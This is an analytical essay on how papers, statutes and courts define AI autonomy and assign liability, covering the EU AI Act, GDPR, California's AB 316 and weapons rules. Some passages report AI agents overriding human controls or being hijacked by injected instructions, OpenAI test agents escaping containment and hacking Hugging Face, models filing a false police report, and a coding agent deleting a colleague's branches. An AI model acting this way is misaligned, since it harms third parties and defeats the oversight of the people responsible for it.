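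*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* argues that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Its four authors, from the AI company Hugging Face, examined how giving the model more control of the program affects each of the values that developers and vendors associate with agents, such as accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety.

Greater autonomy has both benefits and risks for some values. For example, an agent that needs less guidance is more helpful, but it may also replace people's jobs. More autonomy also worsens the existing problem of language models producing false statements that look correct. A chatbot's user reads the mistake, but an agent working in several steps uses it as input to the next step, so errors compound. If an agent can write and run any code, the effects of such an error have no fixed limit, and the agent could override the controls that people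 placed on it. An outsider can also hijack an agent by feeding it instructions, then use the confidential information it reveals to harm other people. The paper concludes that developers should avoid fully autonomous agents and build semi-autonomous ones, which keep some human control.

One objection is that risk depends heavily on what an agent can reach. Feng and colleagues think carefully developing a level 5 agent may be justified in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. They add that human intervention can make results worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also regard full autonomy as undesirable, but make an exception for a system that is contained, limited in its abilities and robustly aligned, meaning it dependably pursues what people want.

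Anthropic's data illustrate the objection. On its ten-point scales, routine checks of whether a computer system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores are Claude's own rough estimates, and they compare different tasks. A defender of the paper could reply that giving an agent more freedom at any *one* task still raises the risk. That seems right for moving chemicals and for most other work where a competent person would catch mistakes. It is much less clear that more freedom raises the risk where the person approves everything without reading it.

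The paper's definition of fully autonomous agents is a bigger problem than its argument. The paper describes them as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels omits that condition and puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top. Under the table's definition, the paper opposes ordinary coding agents, even one that asks permission before running each command. With the condition included, it opposes only agents that nothing confines, so a coding agent restricted to one folder is acceptable. The condition makes the paper's position easier to defend, and a legislator who borrowed the definition should keep it.

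*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the same conclusion about different machines. It uses three levels of autonomy: achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing one's own objectives. It defines fully autonomous AI as AI that is at the third level and lacks responsible human oversight. A coding agent that writes and runs code without restriction to finish an assigned task is not fully autonomous by this definition. An investment program that formed its own goals without oversight would be, even if it could use only a fixed set of tools and never wrote code. Two legislatures that banned "fully autonomous AI" could therefore each permit systems the other prohibited, if they took their definitions from different papers.

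### When a clinician reviews every output

Some definitions make human review the test of whether a system is autonomous at all. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, study AI that diagnoses patients in sub-Saharan Africa. They call a system an autonomous diagnostic agent if it meets three conditions:

- it analyses a patient's symptoms, images or test results without needing a clinician's input at the time
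- it produces a diagnosis, a priority or a recommendation that someone is meant to act on
- no mandatory human review comes between that output and the clinical action

The definition excludes any system if a qualified clinician reviews and takes responsibility for every output. Brown and Yamoah exclude these systems because accountability usually falls on whoever makes the decision. A doctor who endorses a result is accountable for it, but if nobody reviews the result, it is unclear who is accountable, and the patient may have no recourse.

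Brown and Yamoah's cases show why they care about the difference. In Tanzania, clinics screen for tuberculosis with software that reads chest X-rays, mainly because it works where there are no radiologists. In an early validation study, its scores had an area under the curve of 0.84, meaning a randomly chosen patient with tuberculosis would score higher than a randomly chosen patient without it about 84 per cent of the time. The scores are useful, but a patient whom the software wrongly clears may go home untreated and infect others. Brown and Yamoah report that patients do not learn that software read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human to check it.

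In Ghana, chatbots on mobile phones ask people about their symptoms and recommend whether to seek care. Brown and Yamoah count these as autonomous because no clinician is involved. Feng and colleagues' levels would make them seem less autonomous, because the patient is the user and decides whether to go to a clinic. A scheme built around the user assumes that the user can judge the agent's work, but someone who consults a chatbot because they have no doctor usually cannot.

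The exclusion for reviewed systems is reasonable if the review is real. But suppose a hospital requires a doctor to sign off on every X-ray result, and the doctor signs several hundred a day without opening the images. Because review is mandatory, the software fails the third condition and is not an autonomous agent, even though nobody checks its diagnoses. Patients would then not be guaranteed the protections that Brown and Yamoah propose for autonomous agents, such as being told about the software and being allowed to ask for a human decision, and the doctor would be answerable for every mistake.

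The third condition would be harder to evade if it depended on what reviewers do. A hospital could claim the exclusion only if its records showed that clinicians opened the images, had time to examine them, and sometimes disagreed with the software.

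## How civil law treats autonomy: as a scope test and as an excuse

Outside criminal law and the law of war, lawmakers can use autonomy as a scope test, attaching a duty only to systems that work with a certain independence. Companies can also use it as an excuse, arguing that they should not have to pay because their system acted by itself. The European Union has used autonomy as a scope test in its rules on AI and personal data, and California has passed a law against using it as an excuse.

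### The AI Act's low threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment, but it does not have to. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, a system needs only some degree of independence from human involvement to count as autonomous.

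Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the autonomy requirement excludes only systems that work solely under full manual control. If a recruiter types in the details of forty applicants and a program ranks them, the program is autonomous enough because nobody specified the ranking. This holds even if the recruiter reads every application and ignores the ranking, which would put the program at about level 4 on the engineers' ten-step scale. The requirement of inference excludes more software, and the guidelines use it to leave out ordinary spreadsheets and databases.

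Because the autonomy condition excludes so little, the Act's heavier duties depend on what people use a system for. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. A bank or employer that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

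Oversight measures must then suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. A program that ranks applicants and one that rejects them automatically are both high-risk, but the second needs stronger safeguards because it is more autonomous. Classifying a system by risk before considering its autonomy is better than starting with autonomy, because an employer then cannot escape the duty by adding a reviewer who clicks "confirm".

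The Act makes one exception for systems with a listed purpose, which are not high-risk if they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exception does not cover systems that profile people. For other systems, the provider first decides whether the exception applies, much as a carmaker assigns its own SAE level. The provider must document its reasons, and a regulator can challenge them.

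Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For now, a European who is refused a loan because of a credit-scoring program has to rely on an older law, which uses a much stricter test of autonomy.

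### "Solely automated" decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that has legal effects, or affects them in a similarly significant way, if it is based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

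Here, as in Brown and Yamoah's definition of an autonomous diagnostic agent, the protection applies when no human is involved, so an organisation has a reason to add one. European data protection authorities anticipated this and advised that token human involvement does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Their advice did not cover the harder case in which one company produces a score and another company's employee makes the decision.

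SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whom to lend to.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from someone with a poor score. The judges also saw that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. The lender could say that a human had decided, SCHUFA could say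 that it had only calculated the score, and the applicant could not get an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the score worked.

The ruling changed the question from who formally makes the decision to what determines it. This is easier to investigate than a reviewer's state of mind, because a lender's records show how often its staff departed from the score. The ruling also places the duty to explain on the company that can do so, as Bovens's relationship of accountability requires.

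The same reasoning would probably apply to the doctor in the previous section who signs several hundred X-ray results a day without opening the images, so the software's result would still be the decision despite the signature. However, the Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. A lender whose staff overrule one score in a hundred clearly draws strongly on the scores, but it is much less clear how a court should treat a lender whose staff overrule one in five.

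### The defence that California removed

Under California's AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent run the heating in an apartment building. During a cold week the agent turns the heating off to save money, the pipes burst, and a tenant sues over ruined furniture. The table sorts the arguments the landlord might make.

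| The landlord's argument | Whether AB 316 allows it |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to turn off the heating, and I did not | No |
| No careful landlord could have foreseen this kind of failure | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The pipes had already burst when the agent acted | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| The software company had released a faulty update | Yes, as evidence of another party's fault |
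| The tenant had left the windows open | Yes, as evidence of the tenant's own fault |

The law does not make the landlord liable. In a negligence claim, the tenant still has to prove that the landlord failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. If everyone involved took reasonable care, the tenant may recover nothing, as before.

The barred argument is close to the permitted one about foreseeability, because a landlord's claim that the agent behaved unpredictably is relevant to both. The California Legislature's final analysis of the bill suggests how to distinguish them. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, offers defences when harm comes from an independent cause. If a vandal had sawn through the pipes, the landlord could blame the vandal. The best reading of AB 316 is that the landlord cannot blame the agent in the same way, but can still show that a careful person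 would not have expected the failure.

The statute does not define "autonomously", and a definition is hardly necessary, because a defendant gains nothing by proving that its system was highly autonomous. Courts therefore have little reason to measure how autonomous a system was. The law defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which resembles the European wording and is about as broad. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as covering everything from search engines to the most advanced models.

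TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability (liability without fault) because it removed arguments about foreseeability and careful design. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability and removed only a theoretical defence that was unlikely to succeed. TechNet's objection had some basis in the early text, which did not mention any other defences. Amendments in September 2025 added the express protection for arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, then told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition.

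The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with the barred defence, so the bill does more to stop a line of argument from developing than to change the outcome of existing cases. It also leaves open a question the Assembly committee raised about how courts should apply claims that require intent, such as fraud and some kinds of discrimination, when the source of the harm is an AI. A company could still argue that it did not intend to discriminate, because that is a claim about its own state of mind and does not blame the machine.

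### Products that go on learning

The European Union's new rules on defective products largely avoid the question of foreseeability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they took every care. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

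The European Union's product liability directive counts software as a product, including software used through the cloud, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court assessing this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. Under the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

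The directive is almost a direct answer to Matthias's argument about machines that learn in use. Under it, the decision to sell a machine that learns is enough to keep the manufacturer potentially liable. The directive relies on the manufacturer's control and on the machine's ability to learn, which an expert can establish by examining the product, rather than on a definition of autonomy.

Control matters because a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product was sold. A robot lawnmower, for example, might be safe when it leaves the factory and later learn to behave dangerously. But under the directive, a manufacturer that can still send the lawnmower software updates retains control over it, and so cannot use this defence for defects in the software or for missing safety updates. Anyone else who substantially modifies the lawnmower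 outside the manufacturer's control and then sells it becomes liable as a manufacturer.

The manufacturer still has an important defence. It is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was in its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Manufacturers of learning systems will probably argue that nobody could have discovered the particular unwanted behaviour in advance. That argument would be strong if the defect is the behaviour itself, but weak if the defect is the absence of limits on what the lawnmower could learn, because engineers have known for decades that learning systems acquire unwanted behaviour. The recital about unexpected behaviour supports treating the absence of limits as the defect, but recitals do not bind courts as articles do.

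The directive also helps claimants who cannot inspect the software. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

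These protections cover fewer harms than one might expect. Three cases from earlier sections show the limits:

- Matthias's robot pet injures a child. The directive covers personal injury, so the manufacturer would probably have to pay.
- Matthias's lift makes an executive miss a meeting. The executive has lost only money, and the directive does not cover purely economic loss.
- A coding agent deletes a colleague's branches. The directive covers the destruction of data, but not of data that people use for professional purposes.

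None of these results depends on how autonomous the machine was. The executive and the colleague could still sue under national law, where they would usually have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Whose act it was

When a program makes a contract or a promise, a court needs to know whose act it was, even if nobody was negligent and nothing was defective. In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can enact as it stands or adapt. It defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions without a natural person having to review them or intervene. This definition covers simple programs with fixed rules as well as AI agents, so it applies whether or not the system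 learns or reasons.

The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, the model law attributes each action to the person who used the system for that purpose. For example, if a café chain's purchasing program orders coffee, the order counts as the chain's, no matter how much freedom the program had in choosing the supplier.

A separate provision covers unexpected orders, such as one for 9,000 kilograms when the program usually orders 90. The order is still attributed to the chain, but the seller cannot rely on it if the chain could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the chain did not expect it. Regretting a purchase is not enough for the chain to disown it. A coffee merchant who has filled the same small order every month would have trouble claiming ignorance, but a new supplier who does not know the chain's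 size might be able to enforce the order.

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency trading platform, B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine cancelled the trades. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, most of the judges looked at what its programmer had known and expected when writing the program. They found no such knowledge, and B2C2 won. This test works for a program with fixed rules, but it would be much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, since no programmer chose the price at which it would sell.

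#### Moffatt and the airline's chatbot

The best-known attempt to blame a chatbot came from Air Canada, in a dispute over a small sum. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about fares for a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could book a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada actually required the request before the flight, and it refused to pay. It argued that Moffatt should have followed a link in the chatbot's answer to the page with the correct policy.

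In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, a position that would be surprising even if the information had come from a human employee. News reports quoted in the Senate analysis attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but the passage in the Assembly committee's analysis shows that this was the tribunal's description of what the argument implied.

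The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether that comes from "a static page or a chatbot". It did not ask how the chatbot worked or how much freedom it had in composing answers. The decision comes from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts, so it is better evidence of how little the argument appeals to an adjudicator than of settled law. It also leaves open the case of a customer who knew the answer was wrong, which the UNCITRAL rule on surprises would handle sensibly.

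### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents. Under the framework, people remain accountable for what agents do, and an agent's autonomy is one of several sources of risk, which also include the data and systems it can reach and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The schemes in the previous section mostly produce a level or a score, but Singapore's framework says an organisation should limit the agent's permissions before it starts work and decide which actions need human approval. It goes further than a rule that only requires a human in the process, because the organisation should also check that the approvers are still paying attention.

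The framework is voluntary, so it creates no accountability in Bovens's sense, because no forum can impose consequences for ignoring it. It could still affect liability indirectly. A court in a negligence case has to decide what a careful organisation would have done, and a published list of precautions makes it harder for a company to argue that the precautions were unknown. Shavit and colleagues wanted agreed good practices for this reason.

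### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the state, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. California had a law on the safety of advanced AI, but it did not cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

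On 16 November California sued OpenAI under older and more general laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, and of misleading the public about the safety of its testing. The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, and impose fines of $2,500 per violation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

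The complaint against OpenAI calls the agents "autonomous" throughout but does not treat their autonomy as an excuse for the company. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably, removed protections for its experiments, used a flawed test environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. At a press conference, Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

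Much will depend on how precisely OpenAI had to foresee the harm. It may well not have expected an attack on this company by this many agents. But courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and an attack on someone else's computers is an obvious risk of testing models that are good at attacking computers. The alleged warning signs are the most important part of the pleading because they would show that the general risk had become specific.

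The state also relies on OpenAI's admission that it has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Incidents that OpenAI knew about before July would support foreseeability, while those it discovered only later would support a different complaint, that its monitoring was poor.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither point is an argument against foreseeability. The first may even weaken a later attempt to make one, because a problem that every major laboratory has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. It works better as an argument about fairness, or about what counted as reasonable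 care in the industry at the time.

AB 316 should stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously, though its wording leaves some doubt. It applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but the plaintiff here is the People of California, and the direct victim was Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the section was meant for ordinary injury claims. The claim about misleading the public avoids this difficulty because it concerns the company's own statements.

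Another lawsuit from the same month treats autonomy as the danger itself. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the fund brought with Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It describes a series of incidents in which models "acted without human intervention", including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs treat greater autonomy as a mark against the companies, so a defendant that stressed its agents' independence would be helping to prove their case.

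### Four ways to assign liability

The legal routes to compensation depend on the definition of autonomy to very different degrees.

| Route | What decides the case | How much depends on defining autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for products | Whether the product was less safe than people may expect | Very little |
| Negligence | Whether the defendant took reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm | Some, because unpredictable behaviour is relevant evidence |
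| Agency law | Whether the machine counts as an agent and acted within its role | A good deal, unless the law simply treats its acts as the user's |
| Legal personhood for machines | Whether the machine qualifies as a person | Nearly everything, unless registration is enough |

Strict liability works best for injured people who cannot find out what went wrong inside a system. However, it makes careful manufacturers pay as well as careless ones, and the Assembly committee acknowledged that extending it to AI could limit innovation. It also requires a product on the market and a recognised kind of damage. Hugging Face could not have used the European directive, because only natural persons can claim under it. Plaintiffs often plead more than one theory of liability. Florida pleads both negligence and strict liability in its suit against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to ABA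 Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

A company that takes reasonable care is not liable in negligence, which gives companies a reason to test their systems. The weakness of this rule is that a claimant has to show what a careful company would have done with a technology that few outsiders understand. Claims become easier to prove as incidents accumulate, because each published failure makes the next one more foreseeable.

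The shared word "agent" makes agency law seem a better fit for AI agents than it is. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another person's behalf, and the principal normally answers for acts within the agent's authority. An employer likewise pays for harm that employees cause in the course of their work. But if a delivery driver takes the van on a private trip and hits a cyclist, the employer may not have to pay. The Assembly committee asked whether owners of rogue AI would similarly claim that the AI had acted outside its duties.

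A court that treated an AI system as an employee would have to decide when the system had acted outside the scope of its employment. Autonomy would then become an excuse again, since the further the system strayed from its instructions, the stronger its owner's defence would be. The UNCITRAL model law avoids this problem for contracts by attributing the system's actions directly to its user. The tribunal in Moffatt's case did much the same by treating the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

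#### Machines as legal persons

Legal personhood would let a machine own property, be sued and pay damages itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making "the most sophisticated autonomous robots" "electronic persons" that would make good the damage they caused. The resolution described autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control or influence. It would be hard to say whether a delivery robot with a remote supervisor met that description, and its owner would have a financial interest in the answer. By 2020 the Parliament had changed its position and held that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a person.

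Registration makes a company a legal person, even though the company isn't autonomous in any philosophical sense. Legislators could register AI systems in the same way and avoid defining autonomy. But a registered agent without money could not pay damages, which would let its owner avoid liability. The Senate analysis of AB 316 quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against developments that would let those who profit from AI avoid liability for its consequences. Lawmakers could require each registered agent to carry insurance, but they could instead require the owner to carry it, as Germany does for the keepers of driverless cars, without creating a new kind of legal person.

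*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) defends a more gradual route. Burgess works from promise theory, which models systems whose parts make their own decisions, and argues that no part can make promises on behalf of another. Whoever receives a request chooses whether to act on it, so an agent that makes its own decisions is responsible for them. As agents become more complex, Burgess imagines people treating them first as artifacts, then as minors and eventually as responsible individuals.

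Burgess infers responsibility from causal independence too quickly. A guard dog also decides for itself whether to bite, and the law makes its owner pay. The comparison with minors is attractive because the law already adjusts responsibility as a child matures. It does so because children come to understand reasons and can change their conduct in response, and they eventually have their own income to pay from. An AI agent might one day meet both conditions, but acting independently does not establish either. Burgess also holds that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it, which in a lawsuit today would lead to much the same result as AB 316.

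American lawmakers are moving away from machine personhood. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Criminal liability would need more care than civil liability, because a fine or a prison sentence expresses blame.

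## The same five systems under each definition

The definitions above classify ordinary systems differently, as well as unusual ones. Five examples show this: a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, a Harpy drone searching for radars, a program that proposes targets for an officer to approve one by one, a car with a level 3 motorway feature switched on, and a coding agent with standing permission to change servers and databases that a company's customers are using.

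Some of the definitions are scales, so they need a cut-off before they can give a yes or a no. The table uses these tests:

- task share: the machine acts without waiting for approval, which is level 6 or higher on the engineers' ten-step scale
- driving role: the system does all the driving while it is on, which is SAE level 3 or higher
- select and engage: the weapon can choose and attack a target without further human intervention, as in the American directive and the Geneva text
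- understanding intent: the system can grasp what its commander or user wants and choose how to achieve it, judged by its behaviour (adapted from Britain's former definition)
- self-government: the system can examine its own goals and revise them for reasons of its own
- user role: the user of an AI system only approves or observes, which is level 4 or 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale

| System | Task share | Driving role | Select and engage | Understanding intent | Self-government | User role |
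|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes* | Not applicable | Yes | No* | No* | Not applicable |
| Harpy | Yes* | Not applicable | Yes | No* | No* | Not applicable |
| Targeting program with an approving officer | No* | Not applicable | No | No* | No* | Yes* |
| Car with level 3 feature on | Yes* | Yes | Not applicable | No* | No* | Not applicable |
| Coding agent with standing permission | Yes* | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes* | No* | Yes* |

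Asterisks mark inferences from a definition's wording. The other entries rest on the definition's own text or on a published reading of it.

Each of the five systems is autonomous under at least one definition, but none is autonomous under all the definitions that apply to it. The most disputable entry is the coding agent's "yes" for understanding intent. An agent built on a language model can turn a vague request into a plan, but the agent that deleted a colleague's branches had misunderstood what the programmer wanted. If one such mistake disqualified it, the entry would be "no", but few human officers would meet that standard either.

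### Which duties apply and who answers

The American duties for the gun hardly depend on how autonomy is defined. The U.S. Department of Defense requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to show operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It also requires the armed services to certify that operators have had suitable training. The gun is already exempt from the senior officials' review because it defends a crewed ship under supervision. The definition matters more in Geneva, where the provisions on control and human judgment would not cover the gun if negotiators had adopted the test of understanding.

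The definition could also affect what Congress learns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress is a forum in Bovens's sense for these weapons, since it can ask questions and cut funding. But the primer contrasts lethal autonomous weapons with human-supervised ones, whereas supervised weapons are autonomous under the directive. Officials who followed the primer could leave the gun out of the report. If the gun shot down a friendly aircraft, the commander who chose automatic mode would have the most to explain, and the sailor at the panel should have to answer only if there had been time to stop the gun.

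For the Harpy, the definition affects when someone has to check the target. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their target is a military objective. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack. When a pilot fires a missile at a chosen aircraft, people can finish all four before launch. With the Harpy, people decide beforehand that active hostile radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set how close a match must be, but the drone carries out the remaining tasks after launch.

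According to the Lieber Institute article, the ICRC holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make will be lawful. Sari objects that nobody can verify a particular target before the weapon has found one, and that the ICRC's reasoning would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. This objection seems too strong, because a commander who launches a Harpy over a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships can know that any strike will be lawful without knowing which ship it will hit. The objection is much more convincing over an inhabited valley, where the drone would have to return the decision to a person, check the target itself to an adequate standard, or break off whenever it met a case it could not assess.

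Under Britain's old test, the Harpy would not be autonomous. It would still be subject to the law of war, but not to the more specific requirements in the July 2026 draft, which include adequate predictability and testing in realistic and variable conditions. The ICRC calls these essential to making human control meaningful. Under either definition, the commander answers for where and how long the drone searches, and the state answers for what its forces do. The maker has more to explain under the select-and-engage definition, because reviewers have to examine how well the drone checks its own targets.

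The targeting program falls outside the Geneva text, including its provisions on control, because an officer intervenes before each strike. U.S. Department of Defense policy still covers the program, because the policy's semi-autonomous category includes weapons that point out potential targets to operators. That category has the same duties on training and understandable displays as the autonomous one. The officer is responsible for each approval, and the commander for how many approvals the officer has to make in an hour. A certificate of the kind Feng and colleagues propose would also require the maker to show that the program always waits for approval.

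Classifying the car as autonomous relieves the motorist of the duty to watch the road. If the maker relabelled the level 3 feature as level 2, the motorist would have that duty again and, in Britain, would be responsible for the driving instead of the company. The task-share test cannot distinguish level 3 from level 2, because a level 2 feature also steers and brakes without waiting for approval. In Germany the keeper, usually the owner, pays under either label.

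The coding agent has no duties under the weapons or driving rules. Even a military agent that attacked an enemy's computers would fall outside the American directive, which excludes cyber capabilities. A rule based on task share or user role could require the company that granted the standing permission to show that someone would notice a bad change and be able to reverse it. The maker would have to justify the default settings. Without such a rule, the company doesn't have this control duty, although it can still be liable for negligence. The agent could be a candidate for blame only under the self-government test, which it fails.

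### What changes the answers

Moving the cut-off changes the most answers under the task-share definition. With a cut-off at level 5 of the ten-step scale, where a computer acts once a human approves, all five systems would be autonomous. A cut-off at level 6 would exclude the targeting program. A cut-off at level 10 would probably exclude all five, because people can stop the gun, take back the wheel and interrupt the agent, and even a Harpy that nobody can recall searches only where its crew sent it. The user-role test is nearly as sensitive. Raising its cut-off from level 4 to level 5 would exclude the targeting program and arguably the coding agent, because the programmer can still give the agent new instructions.

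A capability test and a test of actual use can classify a system differently if it has more than one mode. Suppose the targeting program has a setting that sends coordinates to a missile without approval, but nobody has ever turned it on. Under the Geneva text's capability test, the program and the missile together would be an autonomous weapon, even though the officer's work had not changed. Under a test of actual use, they would not be one until somebody turned the setting on.

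The capability test puts the burden on the maker and the state that buys the program, since they can either remove the setting or accept the duties. A test of use puts it on commanders, who must know and record which mode their units are using. The U.S. Department of Defense gives commanders a related duty to ensure that, without specific approval, nobody uses or modifies a weapon exempt from senior review in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

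A supervised car does not count as autonomous under Britain's 2024 Act, but a supervised gun does under the American directive. The difference makes sense because the label relieves a motorist of duties but adds duties for a military. Britain's narrow definition protects other road users from people who stop watching too soon. If the American definition were equally narrow, the military could avoid the added duties by assigning someone to watch. A weapons treaty that copied the driving definition would exempt the gun whenever a sailor was at the panel.

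A rule must also specify whether it applies to a function, a device or a network. SAE International's levels classify functions, while weapons reviewers have usually assessed devices, and CSIS wants them to assess software too. The choice became more pressing in March 2026 when, according to CSIS, the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, software built for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme of record.

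Suppose an army replaces the approving officer with a second program that checks the first one's proposals. Judged as a network, the missile and the two programs now choose and attack targets with no human involved, even though the missile itself only flies to coordinates and neither program fires anything. The user-role test would not detect this change, because under that test the user can be another AI system.

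### An approval step that changes nothing

A company sells software that finds military vehicles in drone video and sends their coordinates to missiles. The company adds a screen where an officer must tap "confirm" before each launch, so that the system won't be classified as autonomous. During one attack, forty targets arrive in ten minutes. The officer has fifteen seconds for each, sees a small image and a confidence score, and confirms all forty, including an ambulance.

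Read literally, the Geneva text does not cover this system because a human intervened. The officer is accountable for the ambulance despite knowing almost nothing about the targets, and the company can say that its software only made suggestions.

The capability test prevents the crudest version of this. If the software can launch missiles with the screen turned off, the system can attack without intervention, so the text covers it. To avoid being covered, the company would have to make the confirmation impossible to bypass. That is an improvement, but the officer would still have only fifteen seconds.

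The Lieber Institute article recommends wording that would close a related loophole. A definition that lists "identify, select and engage" lets a maker give a person a token part in one of these functions, such as ticking a box marked "tank", and then argue that the machine no longer performs all three. Sari would drop "identify" and read "select" as including it, because people and machines share both tasks, but the negotiators kept the word. Sari's wording would defeat the argument based on the ticked box. It would not defeat the one based on the forty confirmations, because the officer approved each attack as a whole.

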